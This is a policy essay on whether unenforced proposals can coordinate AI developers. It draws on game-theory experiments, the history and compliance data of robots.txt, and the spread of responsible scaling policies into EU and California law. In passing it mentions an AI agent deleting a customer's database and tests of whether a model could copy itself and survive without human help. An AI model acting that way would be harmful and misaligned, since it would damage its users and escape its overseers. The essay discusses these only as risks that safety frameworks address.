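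In the prisoner's dilemma, the practice is burdensome, and each developer does best if only the other one adopts it. If a developer thinks the other will adopt with probability *p*, adopting is worth 3*p* to her and not adopting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Not adopting is therefore better by 1 + *p*, whatever she believes. That advantage grows from 1 to 2 as she becomes more confident that the other will adopt, so a text that convinces her that others will comply makes her more tempted not to.

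Something has to change the payoffs. Suppose that a developer who doesn't adopt loses customers. If this loss is greater than 2, adopting is better whatever the other developer does, and if it is less than 1, nothing changes. A loss between 1 and 2 produces a third game, known as Hawk-Dove or Chicken. In this game, each developer would rather the other adopted, but would adopt if sure that the other would not.

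Customers might leave only when they have a more careful supplier to go to. If a developer loses 3 by not adopting when her rival adopts, and nothing otherwise, her payoff from not adopting when her rival adopts falls from 5 to 2. The two developers are then in a coordination game, and adopting is the better choice once *p* is above 1/2. A text could then make a difference again.

Repetition can have a similar effect. Suppose the developers face the same choice repeatedly, and each adopts until the other fails to, then never adopts again. With the payoffs in the table, cooperation can last if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. But the developers have to agree on what counts as cooperation. McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, give the example of residents who want to stop overfishing in a bay. They could limit licences, catches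 or fishing days, but unless they agree on one of these, nobody can tell who is cheating. Even an unenforced text could define what counts as cooperation, although the threat of retaliation would still be needed to deter cheating.

### What people do with advice they are free to ignore

Field evidence is hard to interpret because a prominent rule usually comes with sanctions or a respected author, but experimenters can remove both. McAdams and Nadler (2003) had 103 students play a Hawk-Dove game for real money. In each round, two anonymous players chose whether to insist or give way. If both gave way, each got a dollar. If only one insisted, that player got two dollars and the other got nothing. If both insisted, each lost a dollar. Players never met the same opponent twice.

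In some sessions, the experimenter spun a spinner in front of everyone before each round to recommend which player in each pair should insist and which should give way. In others, a student chosen either by lot or for a high score in a quiz on a recent election wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. The experimenters told the players in all these sessions that they were "entirely free to ignore" the recommendation.

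Without a message, 51 per cent of players' choices matched what a message would have recommended, about what chance would produce. The spinner raised this to 65 per cent, the student chosen by lot to 74 per cent, and the quiz winner to 76 per cent. The quiz winner did significantly better than the spinner, but the difference between the two kinds of student leader was too small to be meaningful. The spinner, which everyone knew was random, accounted for more than half of the total effect. This suggests that, at least when readers want to avoid a clash, a proposal's influence may depend less on having a respected author than on having an audience.

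The message also affected how players judged each other. On a seven-point fairness scale, they rated an opponent's choice 5.3 on average if it matched the message and 4.5 if it didn't. They considered insisting fair only when the message had called for it. This suggests that people can start to blame others for ignoring a rule they know is arbitrary, so ignoring it could harm a person's reputation.

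Compliance was much higher when both players had the same interests, as in *Credible assignments in coordination games* (van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, 1992). Each player had three options, and both players ranked the three ways of matching in the same order. An arbiter with no power over the players told them which option to choose. *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2011) reports that 98 per cent of pairs in this experiment reached the best outcome after the arbiter recommended it.

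That result may slightly overstate the arbiter's influence, because the best outcome in that game was also the least risky one to aim for. In the adoption game above, the safe choice is to stay out, which does not lead to the best outcome. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* (Bangun, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2006) tested a game with the same conflict. Most subjects missed the better outcome without a recommendation, but more than 90 per cent of pairs reached it when they were given one.

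### When people ignored the advice

Advice worked less well in groups of strangers. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit had 210 students play a game in which each member of a group picks a number from 1.1 to 1.7. A player's payoff is the lowest number in the group minus half of her own number. If everyone picks 1.7, each gets 0.85. If one person doubts the others and picks 1.1, she gets 0.55 and those who picked 1.7 get only 0.25, so they would have done better to pick 1.1 too.

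When groups stayed together, an instruction to pick the highest number worked as long as everyone received it and the experimenter also read it aloud. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups, the instruction failed, and only a bonus for good performance worked. A small bonus may be enough, since Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit cite earlier work by Brandts and Cooper in which bigger bonuses did no better. They also cite Weber's finding that a large group can coordinate well if it starts as a pair and adds members slowly. A proposal for AI companies might therefore do better if a few companies that regularly deal with each other adopt it first.

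People also tend to ignore advice when they could gain by ignoring it. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, had 192 subjects play another version of Hawk-Dove. In half of the rounds, a computer privately recommended an action to each player before they chose. The experimenters had announced how often it would recommend each combination of actions. The table shows how often players followed four kinds of advice, and how often their choices would have matched it by chance if they had played the game's standard random strategy.

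| What the computer recommended | Followed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| One player insists and the other gives way, at random | 67% | 50% |
| The same, but both give way a third of the time | 73% | 53% |
| The same, but both insist a fifth of the time | 54% | 48% |
| Both give way four-fifths of the time | 60% | 58% |

Players would have earned most on average if everyone had followed the advice in the last row. But if her opponent obeyed, a player whom the computer told to give way could expect about 8 points by insisting and 6.6 by obeying. In the last five rounds, players followed this advice only 51 per cent of the time. Following the third kind of advice was in a player's interest if she expected her opponent to follow it too, but it led to lower earnings than playing without advice. Apparently people follow a recommendation only if doing so is in their interest when others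 follow it, and if it leaves them better off than they would be without it.

McAdams and Nadler's 2008 study comes closest to testing the difference between the coordination game and the prisoner's dilemma. They asked 361 people online to imagine a dispute with a stranger over a cat and to say whether they would insist on keeping it. In a Hawk-Dove version, both sides did worst if both insisted, because the cat might then be destroyed. Telling participants that the law favoured the stranger, but that no court or police officer would act, reduced the share who insisted from 44 to 27 per cent. In a prisoner's dilemma version, the same information reduced it only from 66 to 64 per cent. The theory predicts this pattern, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

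They got a clearer result from 92 law students who imagined negotiating a contract in which each side wanted a different remedy for breach. When both sides preferred either remedy to having no contract, a default rule favouring the other side reduced the share who insisted on their own remedy from 72 to 42 per cent. When each side preferred no contract to giving in, the share fell from 90 to 78 per cent, which could be due to chance. This time the difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

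These were hypothetical choices, and participants who said they had decided what they deserved in the cat dispute almost completely ignored the law. A developer who is sure her own safety method is right may be just as unmoved by a common standard.

### Which safety practices need only agreement?

A practice is self-enforcing if a developer who expects others to follow it does best by following it too. File names such as robots.txt are the clearest example, although a shared name doesn't ensure that crawlers obey the file's contents. A shared format for AI incident reports is similar, because companies can compare their records only if they define the same fields in the same way. Each company may prefer its own format, but most would probably accept a rival's over having no shared format. In the contract negotiation, a default rule similarly changed many people's choices without binding anyone.

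Companies have reasons not to fill in the reports. A company that describes its failures candidly may help its competitors, attract a regulator's attention or give evidence to someone who wants to sue it. The draft SAFE proposal would give its recommendations to everyone, so a company could benefit from others' reports without sending any. This looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Supporters can reply that confidentiality makes reporting less risky, and that companies facing the same attackers gain a lot from early warnings. But these are claims about companies' incentives, and making the text better known would not make them true. The scheme would be more likely to sustain itself if it gave its findings only to companies that report.

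Some safeguards mainly protect the developer who adopts them. If an agent deletes a customer's database, its developer is likely to lose that customer, so she has a reason to require approval before such acts even if no other developer does. But approval requests slow an agent down. If customers prefer an agent that never asks, a careful developer may lose business to a careless one, and developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Which incentive is stronger probably varies by market. A hospital is more likely to pay for the extra caution than someone who wants help booking a holiday.

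Even when developers only need to agree with each other, a text may not bring about that agreement. McAdams and Nadler note that a rule cannot become a focal point if few people know it, if people interpret it differently, or if an existing habit draws more attention. Self-published AI proposals often have all three problems. Since several already cover the same topics, publishing another can make coordination harder, even if the new one is better.

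Costly delays are the most disputed case. A developer that holds back a finished model for three months of safety tests may lose customers to a rival that releases in the meantime. Some see this as a prisoner's dilemma, which would support the Future of Life Institute's call for binding law. The opposing view is that a serious accident would hurt every developer, through new restrictions, lost public trust or the damage itself. A developer that cares enough about this might prefer a joint delay to releasing alone, which would make the situation a coordination game.

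The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game both predict that a developer will not delay if she expects her rival to go ahead, so Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause does not show which model is right. A better test would be what a developer does when she is confident that her rivals have stopped. If she still releases her model, the prisoner's dilemma is the better description. Even in a coordination game, a text would have to make her confident that her rivals will stop, which is difficult when she cannot see what they are training.

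Delay could also be a Hawk-Dove game if each developer thinks a race with no delays would be worse than waiting alone. A proposal for every developer to wait would then resemble the advice that Duffy and Feltovich's players increasingly ignored, because each developer could gain by going ahead while the others waited. Developers would be more likely to follow advice on which of them should wait, but none is likely to volunteer to be the one who does.

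## What does the history of robots.txt show?

Robots.txt began as etiquette for web crawlers and was unrelated to AI safety, but it is the best available evidence of what can happen to a text that nobody enforces. When Martijn Koster published it, he said it was not an official standard and that nobody enforced it. Developers have used it for more than thirty years, and website owners now use it to tell AI companies not to crawl their sites.

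*terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues of 14,000 web domains used in three AI training datasets. In April 2023, robots.txt files restricted AI crawlers' access to hardly any of the text in those datasets. A year later, they restricted access to more than 5 per cent of it, and to more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

### How the file works

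A crawler that follows the convention requests /robots.txt before it fetches anything else from a site. Suppose it finds this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/published/
```

GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data, should stay out of the whole site because the rules under its name disallow paths that begin with "/", and every path does. Any other crawler follows the group marked with an asterisk, so it may read the home page but not /drafts/plan.html. It may also read /drafts/published/report.html, because two rules match that path and the longer one, which allows access, takes precedence.

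The server doesn't check whether a crawler follows robots.txt. Each operator also chooses the name its crawler gives, so a scraper can call itself Googlebot. The file can't allow one use of a page and forbid another. An owner who wants a search engine to index her pages but not train a model on them can ask for this only if the search company uses a different name for each job.

### From a mailing list to an RFC

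Koster first proposed the convention on a mailing list in 1993. In July 1994 he announced the revised text that appears on The Web Robots Pages, and wrote that the developers of most robots in operation had already adopted it or promised to support it soon. In *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, Koster (1996) attributed this support to the convention's simplicity. A site owner could write the file in a text editor, a programmer could easily write code to read it, and nobody had to change a browser or a server.

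Crawler operators had their own reasons to comply. One example robots.txt file from 1994 keeps crawlers out of an endless space of generated pages, which would waste the operator's resources as well as the site's. Site owners wanted search engines to send them visitors. The early web was therefore closer to a coordination game than to a prisoner's dilemma.

AI crawlers have changed those incentives. Chowdhury reports figures from Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, on how many pages a firm's crawlers request for each visitor the firm sends back. In mid-2026 the figure was about five for Google, in the high hundreds for OpenAI, and just under 2,000 for Anthropic after a steep fall. The method misses some visits from apps, and Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, but neither easily explains such a wide gap.

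Koster wanted any later version to be an RFC or a W3C-backed standard. That took another 26 years, and the convention spread in the meantime. According to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019), about half a billion websites relied on it. Google complained that developers had interpreted the "ambiguous de-facto standard" differently, which made it hard for website owners to write rules correctly. It worked with Koster and other search engines to document existing practice and submit a draft to the IETF.

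The IETF published the result in 2022 as RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. The RFC settles cases the 1994 text left open. If a site has no robots.txt file, a crawler may fetch anything, but if a server error makes the file unreachable, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits. It should not use a stored copy of the file for more than 24 hours unless it cannot reach the original.

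The IETF weakened one sentence of the robots.txt standard before publishing it as RFC 9309. A draft from June 2022 described rules that crawlers are "expected to obey" (IETF, 2022), but in the final text crawlers are "requested to honor" them. Both versions add that the rules are not a form of access authorisation. The word "must" appears throughout RFC 9309, but it describes what a conforming crawler does, and nobody is required to build one.

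### The EU's code of practice

EU copyright law gave robots.txt a new role. A 2019 directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use. For online content, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example of how to reserve it. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

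Signatories to the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice promise to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as specified in RFC 9309, along with any later version that the IETF shows to be workable for AI companies and content owners. They also promise to respect other machine-readable protocols if a standards organisation has adopted them, or if they are technically mature, widely used and the product of discussions organised by the EU. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reports that the Commission approved the code as adequate and opened a consultation on which protocols should qualify. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports that the Commission had published no list by October 2026.

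The commitment covers only a signatory's own crawlers and those working on its behalf. Ordinary copyright law governs datasets that somebody else scraped. Following the chapter does not by itself amount to compliance with copyright law, and owners can still reserve their rights in other ways. Signing was also voluntary, and in 2025 Meta refused to sign the code while xAI signed only its safety chapter.

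### Signals meant to say more

Robots.txt gives a page's owner no way to say which uses of the page are allowed, and the IETF has been trying since January 2025 to add one. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains why a nearly finished draft failed at its last call for comments that September. Several participants objected that AI is a technique, not a purpose. On this view, asking people not to use AI on a page is like asking them not to use the Python programming language. Search engines use AI throughout their work, so a general refusal could remove a page from search results even if its owner wants it to appear there.

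The draft's editors then proposed three categories based on purpose: training foundation models, producing AI output for users, and showing search results that link to the source and quote it verbatim. By March 2026, the group had removed many of the contentious terms, according to minutes published by the IETF (2026). A draft of 19 August, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, by Keller and Thomson (2026), has only two categories, AI model training and search. A site could publish "train-ai=n, search=y" to refuse the first and allow the second. Neither category covers an assistant that fetches a page and summarises it without training on it, the use many publishers now worry about most.

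The August draft carries a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* shows that the working group had already moved its target for a companion specification, on how to attach preferences to content, from August 2025 to August 2026. Although they were writing inside a recognised standards body, Keller and Thomson also make the same disclaimer as Koster. They state that the vocabulary does not ensure that anyone follows a preference, and that whoever receives one "has a choice".

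Others have introduced their own signals without waiting for the IETF. Cloudflare introduced Content Signals, which add a line about AI training to robots.txt. A group at the W3C wrote the TDM Reservation Protocol for text and data mining. People have also proposed ai.txt and llms.txt, separate files with instructions or information for AI systems. Chowdhury points out that ai.txt, like robots.txt, has no backing, and that this is stated explicitly in its own text.

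Chowdhury's own proposal, terms.txt, tries to add the enforcement that robots.txt lacks. A site owner lists terms for each part of the site and each purpose, such as free access for search and $0.002 per request for AI training. Crawlers sign their requests with a cryptographic key, so the server can check which company sent them. If payment is due, the server replies with a price and withholds the page until it receives a valid payment. In Chowdhury's prototype, these checks take less than a millisecond per request.

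This design would solve the problem of false names for anyone who signs. But it cannot make a scraper sign, and an unsigned scraper can still read any page that a site leaves open to unsigned visitors. A server also cannot control what a company does with a page once the company has it. Both site owners and crawler operators would need to adopt the design, which comes from one independent researcher, so it faces the same coordination problem as any other self-published proposal.

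### Which crawlers obey?

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues studied traffic on 36 Duke University websites. Over 40 days, 130 crawlers that gave a recognisable name visited the sites. The researchers ran their experiment on one busy site, where they recorded crawlers' normal behaviour under a permissive robots.txt file and then posted three stricter files for two weeks each. The first asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests, the second limited them to one directory, and the third shut them out completely. At the university's request, the last two files exempted eight crawlers, including Googlebot and Bing's.

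The measure of compliance depends on the robots.txt file. For the file with the crawl delay, it is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other two files, it is the share of requests that went to permitted addresses, and under the full ban only robots.txt itself counted as permitted. The table gives the scores for six of the nine types of crawler, with busier crawlers counting for more.

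| Type of crawler | 30-second delay | One directory only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine optimisation (SEO) | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Search engines | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Headless browsers (run by a program, with no window) | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| All nine types | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers comply less as the rules get stricter. Average compliance was lower under the stricter files, but many crawlers already waited 30 seconds before anyone asked them to. Koster had described that interval as accepted practice in 1996. When Kim and colleagues tested 27 crawlers for changes in compliance, they found significant increases in six under the 30-second delay and in twelve under each of the stricter files, so the stricter files changed the behaviour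 of more crawlers.

The search engines' score of 19 per cent under the full ban also needs care, because it may include crawlers that the file exempted, such as Baidu's, which scored zero. The five search crawlers in Kim and colleagues' main list of individual results all scored at least 36 per cent. The row for AI assistants matches the scores of a single crawler, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User.

Kim and colleagues also report that AI search crawlers rarely check robots.txt, yet these crawlers rank third for overall compliance. The two findings come from different measurements. For the frequency of checks, the researchers looked at three sites with mild restrictions and counted a crawler as checking weekly only if it fetched the file in every seven-day window. Fewer than 40 per cent of AI search crawlers and AI assistants did. This measure counts every crawler equally, whereas the compliance average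 gives busy crawlers more weight.

The average also hides large differences between AI companies, as the scores for individual crawlers show.

| Crawler | Operator promises to obey | 30-second delay | One directory only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot (AI search) | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot (AI search) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (AI search) | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
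| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training data) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training data) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance, training data) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

Amazonbot checked the file regularly and obeyed it. Much of the other AI search crawlers' good overall ranking came from the crawl delay, which a slow crawler can satisfy without reading robots.txt. A crawler could also do fairly well under the second file by accident, because the researchers had chosen a directory that scrapers often visit anyway. BrightEdge, an SEO crawler, scored 28 per cent without ever fetching the file. Under the full ban, a crawler that never fetches robots.txt must score zero if it visits at all, and AI search crawlers scored only 35 per cent. Some may have used a stored copy of the file, which Kim and colleagues could not check.

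GPTBot's jump from 31 to 100 per cent is harder to explain. The files were posted in order of strictness, so a crawler that was slow to respond to the second might already have been staying away when the third went up.

An operator's public promise to obey robots.txt was a fairly good guide to whether its crawler did. In the Duke study, 11 of the 18 crawlers whose operators promise to respect the file scored above 90 per cent under the full ban, while none of the ten others scored above 38 per cent. An earlier and much smaller study by Liu and colleagues, summarised by Kim and colleagues, found a closer match between promises and behaviour. Of the seven AI crawlers that visited the researchers' site, six had promised to respect the file and did so, while Bytespider had made no promise and ignored it. Seven crawlers were too few to settle the matter, since the Duke study found that crawlers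 from Apple and BrightEdge largely ignored the full ban even though both companies promise to comply.

Some of the low-scoring crawlers whose operators promise to obey robots.txt, such as Microsoft's and Skype's, generate previews when somebody shares a link. The operators could argue that a tool fetching one page for a user is not a crawler in Koster's sense, because it does not follow links from page to page. Companies whose AI agents browse for a customer could make the same argument.

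All these figures probably overstate compliance among crawlers as a whole. Most of the visits in the Duke data came from visitors that did not match a known crawler, and an operator who wants to ignore the rules has good reason to hide a scraper among them. Chowdhury recounts that in August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that barred its declared crawler. Impersonating a respected crawler seems to have mattered less at Duke. Kim and colleagues found signs of it for 18 crawlers, but only 33 of 9,103 visits under Googlebot's name looked suspicious, perhaps because the university already filtered out many impostors.

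### Who writes the refusals?

In October 2026 Lawenda checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites for signals refusing AI training. Only 1.3 per cent had one, ranging from 0.7 per cent in Germany to 3.8 per cent in the Czech Republic. In every country more than 93 per cent of the refusals relied mainly on crawler rules or Content Signals, nearly all of them in robots.txt. The TDM Reservation Protocol, designed specifically for this purpose, was the main signal in less than 2 per cent of refusals.

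Many owners had probably never made the choice. Software suppliers' default settings produced 78 per cent of the Czech refusals and 71 per cent of the Slovak ones, mostly through Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops and found that the same line had appeared on 23 of them between early August and mid-September 2026. In the other three countries, defaults accounted for 15 to 20 per cent of refusals.

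When a supplier refused AI training by default, 60 to 95 per cent of its sites carried the refusal, compared with at most 2.1 per cent when owners had to switch it on. One company's decision can therefore spread a convention further than years of advocacy aimed at site owners. Defaults also weaken the claim that each refusal reflects what an author wants, and Lawenda notes that the law has not settled whether a supplier's default counts as the rightholder's decision.

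The true share of sites that refuse AI training is probably higher than these lists show. Lawenda took the addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which leaves out sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.3 per cent of sites refused AI training, compared with 2.9 per cent on the Common Crawl list.

### What courts have made of the file

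American courts have mostly treated robots.txt as evidence of what a site owner wanted. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered an auction-comparison firm to stop searching eBay's site with robots. The court relied on trespass to chattels, an old rule against interfering with other people's belongings, in this case eBay's servers. eBay's robots.txt file excluded such robots, but eBay had also told the firm to stop and tried to block its addresses. The file helped to show that the visits were unwelcome, but the court did not make ignoring it unlawful. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's supreme court held that this kind of trespass requires actual or threatened harm to the computer system, which a slow and careful crawler may never cause.

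Leaving crawlers unrestricted can count against a site owner in court, though not always. In *Field v. Google* (2006), an author had let all robots into his site and left out a standard tag that would have stopped Google from offering stored copies. A court in Nevada found that he had given Google an implied licence. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a court in New York refused to infer that a news-clipping service had a licence because robots.txt restrictions were absent.

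The most direct American ruling on robots.txt and AI training came in December 2025. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had ignored its robots.txt files and so bypassed a technical access control, which US copyright law forbids. The judge dismissed that claim, comparing the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. He did not decide whether the copying itself infringed copyright.

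A notice such as robots.txt can matter more in Europe, because the 2019 copyright directive gives legal effect to a valid reservation of rights, but courts have not settled what makes a reservation valid. In *Kneschke v LAION*, a photographer sued the makers of a dataset that included one of his pictures. An agency's website had stated in ordinary language that automated use was prohibited. According to Lawenda, the Regional Court of Hamburg suggested in 2024 that such language might count as machine-readable, though its decision did not depend on the point. In December 2025 the higher court called the question disputed, described the machine-readability requirement as open to any technology and listed robots.txt among the forms under discussion. The photographer lost in both courts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for September 2026 and had not decided the case by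 October.

Lawenda also describes two rulings that deal with robots.txt more directly. The Budapest Court of Appeal accepted the file as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. In a case about a news-monitoring service, the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that a file excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient. If other courts follow the Amsterdam ruling, many site owners' files could also be found insufficient. In Lawenda's survey, between 20 and 42 per cent of the sites that refuse AI crawlers by name, depending on the country, name only one company's crawlers.

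### What formal adoption changed

RFC 9309 standardised decisions that programmers had previously made for themselves, such as what to do when a server fails. It also gave the convention a body that can revise it, which is why the IETF can now attach AI preferences to it. Finally, it gave the EU code's drafters a stable text to cite. They might have referred to robots.txt anyway, but compliance would have been harder to check if developers interpreted the convention differently.

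Half a billion sites already used robots.txt when it became an RFC in 2022. The RFC created no duty to comply and no way to detect a breach, and three years later the judge in the Ziff Davis case treated the file as a request. It is unknown whether crawlers obey more often than they did before 2022, because Kim and colleagues measured them only in 2025. The crawl delay, the instruction with the highest average compliance in their experiment, is not in the RFC.

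Site owners who want to do more than ask crawlers to stay away are turning to technical barriers. Chowdhury reports that Cloudflare planned to start blocking training crawlers and AI agents by default on 15 September 2026, on pages with advertising on every new site that joins its network. Owners can switch the block off, but a crawler that Cloudflare recognises cannot get past it by ignoring robots.txt.

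## How have informal proposals reached company policy and law?

Robots.txt spread because many programmers and site owners each decided to use it. Proposals about the most capable AI models need support from far fewer people, since only a few companies train such models. An idea can therefore get from a small non-profit's website into a statute in two years. But a proposal's influence is easy to exaggerate, because authors like to take credit for later rules and a company that has to obey a law may like to be seen as having inspired it.

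### How to tell influence from coincidence

A citation is the simplest evidence of influence. If a company thanks a proposal's author by name, its staff have at least read the proposal, though the company may have ignored most of the advice. A missing citation proves little, because statutes rarely credit anyone.

Shared wording is stronger evidence that a policy or law drew on an earlier proposal when the wording is unusual. Anyone writing about AI safety could use "assess the risks" without copying it, but two groups are unlikely to coin "responsible scaling" independently.

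Timing is more useful for ruling out influence than for establishing it. Legislators can't have taken a clause from a letter written after the law. But drafts circulate in private, so publication dates can mislead. Anthropic's scaling policy took effect a week before the research group ARC Evals published the proposal behind it, so the dates alone would suggest that ARC Evals had copied Anthropic.

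People also carry ideas from proposals into policy. When the same person helps to write a proposal and the policy that follows it, the two are certainly linked, but the published proposal may have had little influence on the policy.

Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without a proposal. If its main idea is missing from documents written just before it but appears in those written just after, the proposal probably made some difference, though probably less if several other groups were urging the same thing at the time.

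### Responsible scaling policies

In September 2023 ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed that leading developers adopt *responsible scaling policies*, an early form of frontier safety framework. The group became METR that December and now hosts the proposal on its website as *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR wanted each policy to cover five things: the capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue scaling, the protections that would contain them, the tests that would give early warning, the response if a model passes a limit before the protections are ready, and a way for outsiders to check that the company follows the policy.

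In one of METR's examples, a model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols for biological weapons. Its developer would have to stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from taking the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the developer couldn't keep that help from users, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it couldn't protect the weights, it should secure them as well as possible and build no more models with such capabilities until its security improved.

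By almost every test, an informal proposal influenced Anthropic's first policy. Anthropic (2023) wrote that its commitments were "in the spirit of" the framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. METR credits Christiano with much of the idea's intellectual content, and he was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the company's board. Anthropic also consulted Christiano and ARC Evals on its tests of whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help, and it set the limit at 50 per cent success across a list of tasks. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities.

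Anthropic would probably have published some safety policy in 2023 even without its collaboration with ARC Evals. That July, it had joined other companies in making voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security, vulnerability reports and the labelling of AI-generated content. Those commitments included no capability thresholds and no promise to pause, so the collaboration most likely added both.

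The British government took up the idea within weeks. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, describes nine processes for AI companies, six of which come from the July commitments. Before those six, it sets out "responsible capability scaling", which involves risk thresholds, specific safeguards at each threshold, and preparations to pause if the safeguards are not in place. The government told readers not to treat the document as policy that companies must enact.

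Politicians were also discussing responsible scaling before METR published its proposal. METR's post links to two earlier discussions of it, one in a speech by Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and one in a press release from a California state senator. METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties. The published proposal may have done less to persuade officials than to give everyone the same list of components.

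Britain also set a deadline, asking leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul, Britain and South Korea turned the request into a pledge, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists sixteen companies, including Amazon, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, to explain how it would stay below them, and to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in France. In the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

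Anthropic (2026) says that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI's came after three months and Google DeepMind's after eight, four days before the Seoul summit opened. The summit explains the timing of Google DeepMind's framework at least as well as Anthropic's example does, but it doesn't explain why the framework was so similar to Anthropic's.

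### From company frameworks to law

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to write such a framework and give it to the AI Office. California's SB 53, signed into law that September, requires large developers to publish one. The table shows how METR's idea appears in each of the five texts.

| Text | Limits on dangerous capabilities | If safeguards fall short | Who can act on a breach |
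|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, September 2023 | The developer names them in advance | Pause, with an exception if reckless rivals press ahead | Nobody |
| UK paper, October 2023 | Risk thresholds, with testable observations | Be prepared to pause | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Thresholds at which risk is intolerable | In the extreme, do not develop or deploy | Nobody |
| EU code, July 2025 | Tiers of systemic risk | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | The AI Office |
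| SB 53, September 2025 | The developer describes its own | No duty to stop, unless the developer's own framework contains one | California's attorney general |

Anthropic also says that the principles behind these voluntary frameworks helped to inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code. The claim is plausible, though Anthropic has an interest in making it. Scott Wiener, the senator behind the 2023 press release, later wrote SB 53. By 2025 most of the companies it covers already had frameworks, so he could ask them to publish and follow those. METR had predicted this in 2023, describing voluntary policies as a "testbed" for later regulation.

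Other people shaped these laws too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of academics for advice. SB 53 fits their emphasis on transparency at least as well as it fits METR's proposal. In Europe, the AI Act already obliged providers to assess and reduce systemic risk, so the code's drafters would have needed some document in which companies explained how. There is a good case that METR's idea gave that document its form, but a much weaker one that no such duty would exist without METR.

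METR had also expected outsiders to seek higher safety standards than developers had set for themselves, but SB 53 mostly requires developers to write down their own standards and follow them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer faces a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic addresses these legal requirements in a separate compliance framework, so it can revise its voluntary policy on its own terms.

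METR then published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that any developer may use without permission or credit. Its markings show which passages come from the EU code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. In the August 2025 version, a model reaches one sample threshold for cyberattacks if it can solve, half the time, problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. A developer would need strong protection against theft before building such a model, and would have to check customers' identities before giving them access to its advanced hacking abilities. METR warned in the November version that it did not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, but a company could still complete it and show it to a regulator.

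The companies' own documents may have kept only part of the original idea. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent. In many frameworks, the company said only that it "may consider" a step as serious as a pause. No company scored above 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

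These scores depend on a demanding risk-management framework that SaferAI researchers helped to develop, and they measure what companies wrote, not what they did. But they suggest that companies took up the idea of publishing a safety framework more readily than the contents proposed for it. Stelling and colleagues counted only twelve published safety frameworks, so at least four of the Seoul signatories had not produced the one they promised.

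### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

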